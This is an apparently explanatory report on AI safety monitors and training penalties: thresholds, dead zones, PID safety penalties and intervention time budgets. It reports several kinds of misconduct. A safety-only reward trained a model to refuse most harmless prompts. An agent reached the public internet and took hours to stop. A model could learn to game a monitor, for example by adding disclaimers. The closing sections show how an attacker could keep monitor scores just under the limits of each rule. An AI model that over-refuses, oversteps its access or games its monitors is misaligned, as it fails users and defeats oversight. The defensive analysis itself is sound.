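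The effect of the last row depends heavily on who the user is. A Claude user can switch back to Fable at any time, which keeps treatment steady for ordinary users. It does little to stop a determined one, so the classifier has to catch the next harmful request itself. A restriction that only the company can lift is harder for a determined user to get around, but an innocent user has to wait for the company to lift it.

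### Steady treatment or a quick way back

How long a restriction should last depends on how likely the harm is to continue and how bad it would be. Suppose a flag leaves a 10% chance that a conversation is harmful. Keeping the restriction for another message is worthwhile if wrongly releasing a harmful conversation is more than nine times as bad as wrongly restricting a harmless one. In the running example, one more message with a typical safe score of 0 lowers the chance to about 1.5%, which raises the required ratio to 66. A second such message raises it to about 490.

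A ratio of 490 is easy to defend for instructions that could help someone make a biological weapon, so a long hold or a latch makes sense there. It is much harder to defend for an emotional message that might get a slightly worse answer from the default model, which supports OpenAI's decision to switch back quickly. The calculation assumes that harmful users keep sending harmful-looking messages, so a quick release is less safe if someone deliberately sends harmless ones to end the restriction.

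A restriction should also be no broader than the evidence for it. OpenAI's additional checks on GPT-5.6 can slow every request from an account because of that account's activity in one field. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, and that a flagged science question sometimes moved the work to Opus 4.8 partway through. In a long task, a single false flag can affect many unrelated steps.

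The longest restrictions need the most reliable way to correct mistakes. Meta is moving more of its moderation to AI, but people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). The Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's decisions, upheld a permanent ban in a case involving threats of violence, but said this was not a general endorsement of how Meta bans and restricts accounts.

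An appeal helps only people who know about the restriction and challenge it. Since July 2024, Meta has also periodically reviewed the longer-than-usual restrictions it can impose on public figures who incite violence during civil unrest, to check whether those restrictions are still appropriate. An AI service could review its open-ended account restrictions in the same way, without waiting for users to appeal.

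## Do reward and penalty thresholds in training oscillate too?

Yes, and they can oscillate even when the score has no noise. A training penalty changes the model's behavior, which changes the next score. If the penalty overcorrects, the score swings past its target, and the correction back may overshoot too. A content filter doesn't change the model it scores, so its decisions usually flicker because the score is noisy. With a training penalty, the developer also has to allow for how strongly the model responds to each adjustment.

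Most measurements of these swings come from simulated robots. Work on language models is mainly theoretical, with a few training experiments on related problems.

### PPO's dead zone

A single oversized update can ruin a model during reinforcement learning. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limits the size of each update. One version uses a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old ones. After each update, a simple rule resets the strength of the penalty:

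1. If the divergence is below the target divided by 1.5, halve the penalty.
2. If it is above 1.5 times the target, double the penalty.
3. Otherwise, leave the penalty alone.

Schulman and colleagues don't use the term, but the middle range is a dead zone. With a target of 0.01, the zone runs from about 0.0067 to 0.015. Suppose the penalty starts at 1 and five updates produce these divergences:

| Divergence | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
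|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for the next update | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The penalty changes twice. Without a dead zone, it would change after every update.

In a feedback loop, a dead zone also has to be wide enough that one adjustment can't move the measured value from one side of it to the other. If the model adapts fully to each penalty and the updates are small, the divergence is inversely proportional to the square of the penalty. Doubling the penalty then cuts the divergence to a quarter, for example from 0.016 to 0.004, which is below the zone. The rule then halves the penalty, the divergence returns to 0.016, and the cycle repeats forever. To prevent this, the zone's upper edge would have to be at least four times its lower edge, but in PPO it is only 2.25 times.

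In practice, PPO makes only a few passes over each batch of data, so the model doesn't adapt fully and the response is weaker. Schulman and colleagues report that large departures from the target were rare and that the algorithm was not very sensitive to the choice of 1.5 and 2.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" favors clipping over an adaptive penalty. Clipping removes the incentive to change the probability of an action by more than a set proportion, such as 20%. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that an untrained policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping averaged 0.82. The best adaptive penalty averaged 0.74 and the best fixed penalty 0.72, so adapting the penalty gained little over a well-chosen fixed one.

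### What language-model training uses now

PPO and its relatives now dominate reinforcement learning for language models, according to *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025). One common variant, GRPO, combines clipping with a fixed-strength penalty on KL divergence, usually from a reference model. Some work still uses PPO's original rule for adjusting the penalty. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) uses the same factors of 1.5 and 2, and adds upper and lower limits on the penalty.

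Other adaptive penalties have no dead zone. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) changes the penalty in proportion to the error, by at most 4% per update. At that rate, doubling the penalty takes 18 updates, which makes overshooting less likely but leaves a sudden change uncorrected for longer. *Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, has a target range of 0.10 to 0.20 for the divergence. Its controller smooths the divergence, then steers it toward the midpoint of 0.15. It makes corrections even inside the range, so the range is not a dead zone.

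Dead zones and hysteresis are both used to control entropy, a measure of how varied a model's choices are. If entropy collapses, the model keeps producing similar answers and has little left to learn from. Shen found that with a constant entropy bonus, entropy stayed stable for about 200 steps and then began to fluctuate sharply. Shen's method raises the bonus when entropy falls below a lower limit, reduces it when entropy exceeds an upper limit, and leaves it unchanged in between.

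Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, deliberately use hysteresis to make entropy oscillate. Their rule starts raising entropy when it drops to 20% of its initial value, and starts lowering it when it passes an upper threshold. Between the two thresholds, the rule keeps its current mode. The upper threshold starts at the initial entropy and falls steadily, reaching 60% of that value halfway through training and meeting the lower threshold at the end.

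A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained this way beat plain GRPO on all six benchmarks. It scored 31.1% on the 2024 AIME competition, against 24.4% for GRPO. But a fixed schedule that raised entropy in the first half of training and lowered it in the second did even better on five of the six. The benefit probably comes from controlling entropy, and the repeated swings don't seem necessary.

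### Why a safety penalty overshoots

A developer may want a model to earn as much reward as possible while keeping some measure of harm, called the cost, below a limit. The standard approach is to subtract the cost from the reward, multiplied by a penalty that adapts during training:

new penalty = max(0, old penalty + *K* × (cost − limit)).

The penalty grows as long as the cost is over the limit. It is therefore largest just as the cost returns to the limit, and it keeps pushing the cost down.

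Suppose the limit is 10 and *K* is 1. At each update the pursuit of reward raises the cost by 4, while the penalty lowers it by the size of the penalty. A penalty of 4 would hold the cost steady. Start with that penalty and a cost of 14, and update the penalty before the cost each time:

| Update | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
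| Cost | 14 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Cost if the penalty also includes half the current excess | 14 | 8 | 7 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 10.9 | 9.8 |

The cost reaches the limit at the first update, but by then the penalty is twice what is needed. After six updates, both return to their starting values and the cycle repeats. This example has no noise, so smoothing the cost would only add delay and make the swings worse.

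The last row shows the usual remedy, which is to add a term based on the current excess. The penalty then responds sooner to a violation and eases off sooner once the cost falls, so the swings die away.

### PID-controlled penalties

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) tested this remedy in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. A PID controller sums three terms: a proportional term for the current error, an integral term for the accumulated error, and a derivative term for the error's rate of change. The standard penalty uses only the integral term.

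Their experiments used Safety Gym, where simulated robots earn reward for reaching goals and incur cost for touching hazards. With the standard penalty, the cost oscillated or overshot in most environments. The penalty lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the cost, as expected from a badly tuned integral controller. On one task with a four-legged robot, adding a proportional term damped the oscillations at all four cost limits tested, from 50 to 200.

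Raising the integral term's rate, *K*, could also stop the cost from oscillating. Stooke and colleagues varied *K* over several orders of magnitude on a second task, averaging four runs per setting. The oscillations shrank as *K* rose, but the reward fell too. On the first task, a *K* of 0.1 made the penalty jump between its extremes, which hurt learning. In effect, the penalty chattered instead of the cost. With a proportional term, a *K* of 0.001 damped most of the oscillation, and the robot earned more reward.

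The derivative term reduced overshoot by raising the penalty while the cost was still climbing toward the limit. Stooke and colleagues applied it only when the cost was increasing, so it never slowed a decrease. Because derivatives amplify noise, they smoothed this term and measured the change over 15 updates.

Later work found limits to the method. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID penalties on a task with several constraints, where changing the policy to satisfy one affects the others. Only a narrow range of settings tracked the limits steadily. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026) studied environments whose slow, regular changes can lock the penalty into a cycle of its own. In one setting, this happened in only 2 of 50 runs with PID control. But the penalty still swung along with the environment, and PID recovered only a fifth to a quarter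 of the reward that the standard penalty lost. The constraint stayed satisfied during these cycles, so a monitor that checked only for violations would have missed them.

### Do language models show the same cycles?

For language models, the clearest argument is mathematical. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) analyzes training that maximizes helpfulness subject to safety limits. In a simplified version of the problem, the model and the penalty update simultaneously, each using the other's old value, and they spiral away from the solution. Their distance from it grows at each step by a factor of √(1 + *s*²), where *s* is the step size times the strength of the coupling between the model and the penalty. If *s* is 0.1, the distance doubles in about 140 steps.

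The average over steps can still be close to the solution, and many convergence proofs cover only that average. But a developer normally deploys the last version of the model, which may come from any point in the cycle. Li and colleagues propose predicting the next values of the model and the penalty, then using those predictions to make the update. They prove that the last version then converges to the best solution if training can choose any distribution of replies, and comes close to it with a real neural network.

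*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adaptive penalty with a fixed one that applies only while the expected cost is above the limit. The fixed penalty can't accumulate as an adaptive one does, but it can still switch on and off if the cost hovers near the limit. Each swing should be small if the updates are small.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, found a related failure when they trained models to keep replies within an average token budget. The penalty rises when replies are too long and falls when they are short enough. In the basic version, every token saved earned more reward, even when a reply was already within budget, which made replies extremely short.

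Liu and colleagues took no points off replies within budget, so the model gained nothing by shortening them further. They also capped the penalty so that a long correct answer would never score below a short wrong one. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 1. One model's replies shrank by 52% on average, while its accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. The size of the penalty still has no dead zone, because it rises or falls whenever the average length is off budget.

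### When a small scoring error decides the reward

A pass-or-fail reward creates a different problem. GRPO generates several replies to each prompt and adjusts each reply's reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a reply fails if a monitor scores its risk at 0.80 or more. Seven replies score 0.79 and one scores 0.81, a difference that may be noise. The seven passing replies each get an adjusted reward of +0.38, and the failing one gets −2.65. Training pushes the model strongly away from a reply that may be no worse than the others.

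A graded reward doesn't help in this example. If the reward were 1 minus the risk score, the adjusted rewards would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Grading helps when another part of the reward varies more than the risk score. If half of the replies solve the task and earn an extra point, a difference of 0.02 in risk shifts a reply's adjusted reward by only about 0.04. A hard penalty of one point can cancel the whole reward for a correct answer, as it did with the reward-hacking probe described earlier.

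Random errors like these slow learning, but they partly cancel out over many prompts. Persistent errors don't cancel out, so if a monitor always gives lower risk scores to replies that open with a disclaimer, the model will learn to write disclaimers.

### Rewarding only safety

An experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows that a hard reward can distort behavior. The Qwen team trained a 4-billion-parameter model using the version of their classifier that reads finished replies. The "guard-only" reward was 1 if the classifier labeled both the model's reasoning and its reply safe, and 0 otherwise, including when it labeled either one controversial.

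The "hybrid" reward started from a second model's rating of helpfulness. An unsafe reply could score no more than −10, and a refusal no more than −5. The team tested the results on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, with reasoning turned off and on:

| Model | Judged safe, reasoning off / on | Refusal rate, reasoning off / on |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5% / 43.8% | 12.9% / 6.5% |
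| Guard-only reward | 99.7% / 99.7% | 96.6% / 95.2% |
| Hybrid reward | 86.5% / 83.4% | 5.3% / 6.2% |

A model that refused every harmful prompt and answered every harmless one would have a refusal rate of 90.5%. If the rates in the table cover the whole test set, the guard-only model must have refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts with reasoning off and about half with reasoning on. Refusing was the easiest way to earn the full reward, and the reward did not depend on what the user lost.

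The hard reward distorted the model's behavior but did not make it oscillate. The model settled into refusing almost everything, and neither a deadband nor an on-delay would have changed that. The hard steps were not the only cause, because the hybrid reward has them too. It differs mainly in that it also rewards helpfulness and penalizes refusals. A finely graded safety score without those terms could have led to the same behavior.

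The hybrid model answered most harmful prompts with something other than a refusal. With reasoning off, one judge rated 86.5% of its replies safe, while a second judge, WildGuard, rated 98.1% of them safe. That gap is a reason not to treat either figure as exact.

### When should a training run pause?

Pausing a training run differs from pausing a chatbot because the model doesn't change while training is paused. Its score can't recover, so a rule that resumes training only when the score crosses the threshold for clearing the alarm could leave the run paused forever, or resume it because one reading crossed the threshold by chance. If training then continues with the same data and reward, the problem will probably return. The pause should therefore be a latch, which holds until someone resets it, and that person should first make a change, such as correcting the reward or returning to an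 earlier version of the model.

Freezing the model gives the developer time to check a doubtful score. If 2% of a model's replies are harmful, a test on 200 prompts measures that rate with a standard error of about one percentage point. A test on 20,000 prompts reduces the error to about a tenth of a point. The run can therefore pause on fairly weak evidence and resume if the larger test finds nothing wrong, although some computers sit idle during the pause. An on-delay would allow several more updates before anyone checked.

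Brief excursions over a limit are normal while a penalty is settling, and pausing for each one would interrupt the correction. The case for pausing is stronger when the penalty has reached its cap and the cost is still too high, because the controller can't raise the penalty any further. Swings that grow from one cycle to the next are also a good reason to pause. For severe harms, one confirmed case should be enough. A derivative term like the one Stooke and colleagues used makes these decisions easier because it slows the cost's approach to the limit, giving the monitor more readings before the cost reaches it.

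A dead zone can hide a slow drift. PPO's penalty compares each model only with the previous one, so a long series of small changes never triggers an adjustment. If a policy's outputs follow a bell curve of fixed width, 100 updates in the same direction, each with a divergence of 0.01, produce a divergence of 100 from the starting point. The total would be about 1 if the updates had gone in random directions. A second check against the original model would detect this drift.

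The average can also stay steady while the kind of harm changes. If rude replies fall from 2.0% to 1.7% while replies that help with weapons rise from zero to 0.3%, the total stays at 2.0% and the penalty doesn't change. Severe harms need their own limits, with little or no dead zone.

Training may also teach the model to satisfy the monitor without behaving better, which would keep the score inside the dead zone while the behavior got worse. The Qwen team guarded against this by evaluating their models with judges that weren't used in the reward. The decision to pause should likewise depend on at least one monitor that the training reward doesn't use.

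## How long can an intervention safely wait?

A paused training run can wait for a careful check because the model does nothing in the meantime. An agent or a chatbot keeps going while its monitor collects more readings. The wait is safe only if the whole intervention finishes before the harm becomes irreversible:

scoring interval + confirmation delay + computation + stopping time < time from first warning to irreversible harm.

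The scoring interval is the longest the system can run between scores. The confirmation delay is the time added by a rule such as an on-delay or an average. Computation is the time the monitor and any reviewers need to reach a decision, and stopping time runs from that decision until the system stops.

Carmakers work with a similar time budget. The safety standard ISO 26262 defines a fault-tolerant time interval, the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The system must detect the fault and react to it within that interval. An AI model can do harm while every component works as designed, so there may be no fault to measure from, and the time budget for an AI monitor therefore starts at the first warning sign.

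The budget should cover slow detections as well as average ones. In the running example, a two-reading on-delay acts after 2.6 harmful readings on average, and within seven in 99% of cases. A four-reading on-delay acts after 6.3 on average, and within 19 in 99% of cases. The budget should also use the shortest plausible time to harm, especially if someone may be trying to finish before the monitor reacts.

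### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 44 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

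| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the SUV's way |
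| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane; the system recognizes an emergency and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane; the delay ends, an alert sounds and gradual slowing begins |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions. Whenever its classification of the woman changed, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it never detected that she was crossing the road.

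An on-delay has the same weakness if one low score resets its counter, and so does a monitor that counts flags separately for each kind of harm. If that monitor flags an agent once each for unauthorized access, data theft and sabotage, each count is still only one. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changes.

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It applied when avoiding a collision would take harder or more sudden braking than the software's limits allowed. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber intended the delay to keep false alarms from causing extreme maneuvers. Other drivers had already rear-ended its self-driving test cars 25 times in about 18 months, although the NTSB does not say whether sudden braking contributed.

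Most of the available time had passed before the delay began. The system recognized the emergency 4.4 seconds after it first detected the woman. The NTSB calculated that maximum braking within 3.5 seconds of that detection would have stopped the SUV in time. This figure is cautious because a braking car takes longer to cover the remaining distance.

When the system recognized the emergency, the SUV was about 22 meters from the point of impact. Maximum braking on that road could have stopped it in about 21 meters if the brakes had acted instantly. At the software's braking limit of 7 meters per second squared, it would have needed about 27 meters. By the end of the delay, less than 4 meters remained.

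By the end of the delay, the car could therefore no longer physically stop in time, but the software would not have stopped it even if it had acted immediately. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard when it could not prevent a crash, even to reduce the force of the impact. Without the delay, it would have sounded the alert and begun slowing the car gently one second sooner.

The operator was the main safeguard during that second, but the system did not alert her at the start of it. She had been looking down toward her phone and looked up about one second before impact. If a confirmation delay relies on a person to step in, the system should alert that person when the delay starts.

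The NTSB did not name the delay as the probable cause. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also listed several contributing factors:

- Uber's division assessed safety risks inadequately, supervised its operators ineffectively and did too little to counter their tendency to stop paying attention to an automated system. The NTSB traced all three failings to an inadequate safety culture.
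- The pedestrian, whom drugs had impaired, crossed outside a crosswalk.
- Arizona's transportation department did not oversee automated-vehicle testing sufficiently.

The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a response "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development. It objected that the pause removed layers of protection, particularly because the system also would not brake hard to soften a crash. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

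Volvo later simulated its own system and found that it would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognized the emergency. In 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, the car slowed enough for her to get out of the way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but it shows how a late and partial response can still prevent harm. An AI gate could similarly slow an agent down or reduce its permissions while a reviewer checks a warning.

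After the crash, Uber gradually shortened the delay while watching for side effects, then removed it. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it had lowered its maximum testing speed from 45 mph to 25 mph.

### Which harms leave time to wait?

The time available depends mostly on when an action becomes irreversible:

| Action | When it becomes irreversible | Time to confirm |
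|---|---|---|
| Writing harmful text | When the user sees it | As long as the service holds the text back |
| Changing a file that has a backup | When the backup disappears, or someone acts on the changed file | Often hours |
| Making a payment or deleting data permanently | When the system carries it out | None afterwards, so the check must come first |

Restoring a file from a backup doesn't undo what happened in the meantime. If an agent weakens a server's security settings, restoring them an hour later won't reverse a break-in that happened during that hour. Reading a file changes nothing on the computer, but if the agent then sends a password from that file to an outsider, nobody can take the password back. Developers should therefore classify actions by their consequences instead of by the type of command.

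Making an action easier to undo also gives the monitor more time, even if its speed stays the same. For example, a system might keep deleted files for 30 days or send payments the next morning.

### Holding text back

A chat service can hide the confirmation delay by showing each token only after the model has written the next 40. If the gate acts within 40 tokens of the start of a harmful passage, the user sees none of it. The model keeps writing while the buffer holds tokens back, so the monitor still gets the extra readings it needs for an on-delay or an average. Qwen3Guard's two-token rule uses only one token of the buffer for confirmation, and the rest allows for late detection.

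The buffer delays the start of a reply but doesn't slow the rest. At 50 tokens per second, a 40-token buffer makes the first words appear 0.8 seconds later. Withdrawing a flagged passage and trying again adds to the delay. In the Qwen team's test of CARE, the average extra wait was 70 tokens with reasoning off and 101 with it on, or about 1.4 and 2 seconds at the same speed. Most of the test prompts were harmful, so ordinary users would probably wait less on average.

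In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the average quality rating a larger Qwen model gave the replies rose after retries, from 50.0 to 66.4 with reasoning off and from 58.1 to 67.8 with reasoning on.

A longer buffer would help only with harm that the monitor flags late, not with harm it never flags. With reasoning on, the share of replies judged safe rose from 43.8% to only 72.0%. Most of the failures that Kavumba and colleagues found in Qwen3Guard were misses.

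### How long does a halt take?

With agents, checking and stopping can take much longer than scoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers of monitoring, from probes to an automated investigation, followed by a human response.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives time targets for this kind of monitoring. Classifiers score every token, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, the policy is to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

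In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gave a limit of 35 seconds for halting a research job's output. The 35 seconds begin when someone or something decides to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes the system that halts the output. If the August targets still apply, up to an hour of checking could precede that decision.

A model that writes 50 tokens per second can produce 1,750 more tokens in 35 seconds, and a job with 1,000 such agents can produce 1.75 million. A 35-second delay may be acceptable in a sealed test environment, but it is far too slow to stop a payment. Control Room also stops the models' output if Control Room goes down, so a failure interrupts research instead of leaving jobs running that nobody can stop.

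An incident at OpenAI on September 20, 2026 shows why the stopping time needs its own test. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an agent in a training environment reached the public internet, and that an alert came about 12 minutes after its first successful query. A staff member acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. An instant alert would have saved about 12 minutes, while stopping the run within 35 seconds of the acknowledgement would have saved more than two hours.

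### A budget for an agent

Suppose an agent takes one action every ten seconds, and a monitor scores each action when it finishes, taking five seconds to compute the score. The monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of safe ones, and its errors are independent. In tests, the agent takes at least 90 seconds to go from its first suspicious action to sending data outside the company. The time budget for intervening has to hold in 99% of cases.

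| Step | One flag, then halt the job | Two flags in a row, then halt the job | Two flags in a row, then block the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first score | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Wait for further scores | 10 s | 50 s | 50 s |
| Computation | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Stopping | 35 s | 35 s | 1 s |
| **Total** | **60 s** | **100 s** | **66 s** |
| Average safe actions before a false trigger | 100 | 10,100 | 10,100 |

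Halting the job after one flag meets the 90-second deadline, but it would wrongly end a job about every 17 minutes. Requiring two flags makes false halts about 100 times rarer but misses the deadline by ten seconds. The third design also requires two flags, but it saves time by cutting off the agent's access to its tools, which this example assumes takes one second, and leaving the slower shutdown for later.

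A developer can do better still by pausing the agent's tools at the first flag and confirming the flag during the pause. The pause takes effect within 26 seconds in 99% of cases. If an automatic check then takes 20 seconds, a false pause after every 100 safe actions slows the agent by only about 2%. If a person takes five minutes to check instead, the agent is idle almost a quarter of the time, so it makes sense to send people only the cases the automatic check can't settle.

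A paused agent takes no new actions for the monitor to score, so an on-delay that waits for more scores would never end. A stronger classifier or a person has to do the check instead. An on-delay can work when text is held in a buffer, because the model keeps writing and the monitor has new text to score.

OpenAI has built a pause of this kind for long-running agents. Its monitor, described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), reviews an agent's whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user. The user can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. Because the user can reverse the pause, the monitor can act on weaker evidence than it would need for a shutdown that loses the work. But if the user is asleep, a false alarm could still stop the agent for a whole night.

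None of these time budgets is safe for a payment or a permanent deletion, because the harm is done as soon as the action runs. The system has to hold the action until the check finishes, as Claude Code does with its tool calls. If the check fails or times out, the action should stay on hold.

Holding every action for 20 seconds would triple the time this agent needs for its work. If only one action in 50 is irreversible, holding just those would add 4%. To do this, the system must recognize irreversible actions in advance, which isn't always easy. A command that runs a script may look routine even though the script deletes a database, so the system should also hold any action whose effects it can't determine.

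## Can an attacker exploit the delay or the memory?

The time budgets so far assume that harmful behavior doesn't adapt to the monitor. An attacker who knows the rule can keep the scores just within its limits. If the rule requires several high readings in a row, the attacker can cause harm in short bursts. In most tests on industrial control systems, detectors with memory, which added up past evidence, left attackers less room to act undetected than detectors that judged each reading alone. But memory can also let an attacker keep an innocent user restricted by deliberately triggering one false alarm.

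### What each rule lets through

If an attacker always stays below the threshold, the detection rate is zero whatever the threshold is. A more useful measure is how much harm the attacker can do without triggering an alarm.

Return to the running example, where safe scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Tune four rules so that each triggers falsely about once in 300 safe readings. Now suppose an attacker can choose any score from 0 to 5 at each reading, and that the harm done equals the score. To avoid an alarm, the attacker has to stay just below these limits:

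| Rule | Largest single score | Largest total in 12 readings | Largest total in 120 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold of 2.7 | 2.7 | 32 | 324 |
| Three consecutive readings of 1 or more | 5 (the maximum) | 44 | 440 |
| Moving average of three, threshold 1.5 | 4.5 | 18 | 180 |
| CUSUM, limit 4.1 | 3.05 | 14 | 122 |

The consecutive-reading rule lets through the most. An attacker can repeat the scores 5, 5 and 0.9 forever, because every third reading resets the counter and the rule doesn't depend on how high the other two are. Requiring four consecutive readings would be worse, since three out of every four could then be at the maximum.

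The moving average depends on how high each score is, so a score of 4.5 passes only if the scores around it are close to zero. CUSUM, the running total of evidence, is stricter. A score of *x* adds 2*x* − 2 to the total, which has to stay below 4.1, so the scores over *n* readings must add up to less than *n* + 2.05. The attacker therefore gets a single allowance of 2.05 for bursts and otherwise has to average no more than 1.

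The ranking changes if only actions with extreme scores do damage. Suppose a score below 4 is harmless and a score of 4 or more means a deleted database. The single threshold and CUSUM would allow no deletions, the moving average would allow four in 12 readings, and the consecutive-reading rule would allow eight.

A real attacker would need a safety margin, because noise could push a score over the limit. But these limits apply to the score, which may be a poor guide to the harm. If a monitor gives dangerous replies a score of 0, all four rules let them through indefinitely.

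### Detectors with and without memory

Engineers who protect water plants and power grids have studied this problem for longer than AI developers. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) compares two tests for detecting attacks. Both use a model of the plant to predict each sensor reading, then check the prediction error. The memoryless test raises an alarm when a single error is too large. The other, a form of CUSUM, adds up the errors after subtracting a fixed allowance at each step.

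They assume the attacker has taken over a sensor or a pump and knows the model, the test and the threshold. For each setting, they measure how far an undetected attack can push the plant per unit of time, and compare that with the average time between false alarms. A detector is better if it allows less damage at the same false-alarm rate.

An attacker can falsify every reading by the full threshold without triggering a memoryless test. If the monitor uses CUSUM instead, the attacker can use up the threshold only once, and after that each false reading can be off by no more than the allowance.

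Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks, of about 40 minutes each, on a room-sized water treatment plant. The attacks made a tank's sensor report that the water was rising more slowly than it was. The inlet closed when the reported level reached 0.8 meters, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 meters, so an error of 0.3 meters was enough to cause a spill. The memoryless test allowed large spills unless its threshold was low enough to cause frequent false alarms. CUSUM prevented spills at a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes, a rough estimate based on only eight hours of normal operation.

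CUSUM also did better on recorded data from a large US water facility. It did better in simulations of a power grid too, except at thresholds so low that false alarms came every two or three seconds.

The quality of the predictions mattered too. In the power-grid simulations, a better model of the system reduced the possible damage by about a factor of ten. Another attack made the treatment plant's water more acidic. All three versions of the detector used CUSUM, but each used a different model to make its predictions. The attacker needed over five minutes to reach a harmful level with the best model, and under three minutes with the other two. None of the models could keep the attacker from reaching that level indefinitely. An AI developer may likewise gain more from a better monitor than from a better rule for combining its scores.

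Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, give a formula for the advantage. Both of their tests use the square of the prediction error. An attacker can hold the squared error at the threshold, *α*, under the memoryless test, but only at the allowance, *b*, under CUSUM. The error itself can therefore be √(*α*/*b*) times as large under the memoryless test as under CUSUM. They describe this as at least a twofold difference, but the formula gives about 1.5 to 2.1 for the settings they compare.

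Later work mostly supports this. In *Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in the Presence of Sensor Attacks*, Umsonst (2019) found that, on two processes, CUSUM and an exponential average limited the damage more than a memoryless test did. In *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems*, Umsonst and Sandberg (2021) attacked a pair of real heaters and found that an exponential average allowed less damage than a memoryless test.

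The advantage isn't universal. Porter, Joshi and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes*, found in a simulation that undetected attackers could do a similar amount of damage under every detector they tried. They also attacked a wheeled Segway robot as it followed a path. One attack added random noise to the robot's sensor readings. Another replaced them with false readings that imitated normal ones. The table gives the share of time steps at which each detector raised an alarm, with thresholds meant to give 5% false alarms:

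| Detector | Random noise | Imitation of normal readings |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 69% | 3% |
| Exponential average | 51% to 62% | 3% |
| CUSUM | 98% to 99% | 0% |
| Watermark | 100% | 98% to 100% |

Against the noise, averaging did worse than no memory because the added errors went in both directions and partly canceled out. CUSUM added up the squared errors, which couldn't cancel. Against the imitation, memory didn't help because the readings contained nothing unusual to add up.

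The watermark method worked because it used information that the attacker didn't have. The controller added a small secret random signal to the robot's commands, and the detector checked whether the sensor readings responded to it. The method also made steering less accurate, raising the average position error from 2.6 to 5.1 centimeters.

Attackers can also adapt to memory. Against CUSUM, the most damaging undetected attack keeps the running total exactly at its limit. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a second test that checks whether the errors still look random, so an attacker can no longer keep pushing them to the same side. For an AI monitor, a long series of scores just below the limit would be a similar warning sign.

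These results show that memory does not always help the attacker. Its effect depends on whether one low score can erase the earlier evidence, as it can in a consecutive-reading counter but not in a running total.

### Setting off a safeguard on purpose

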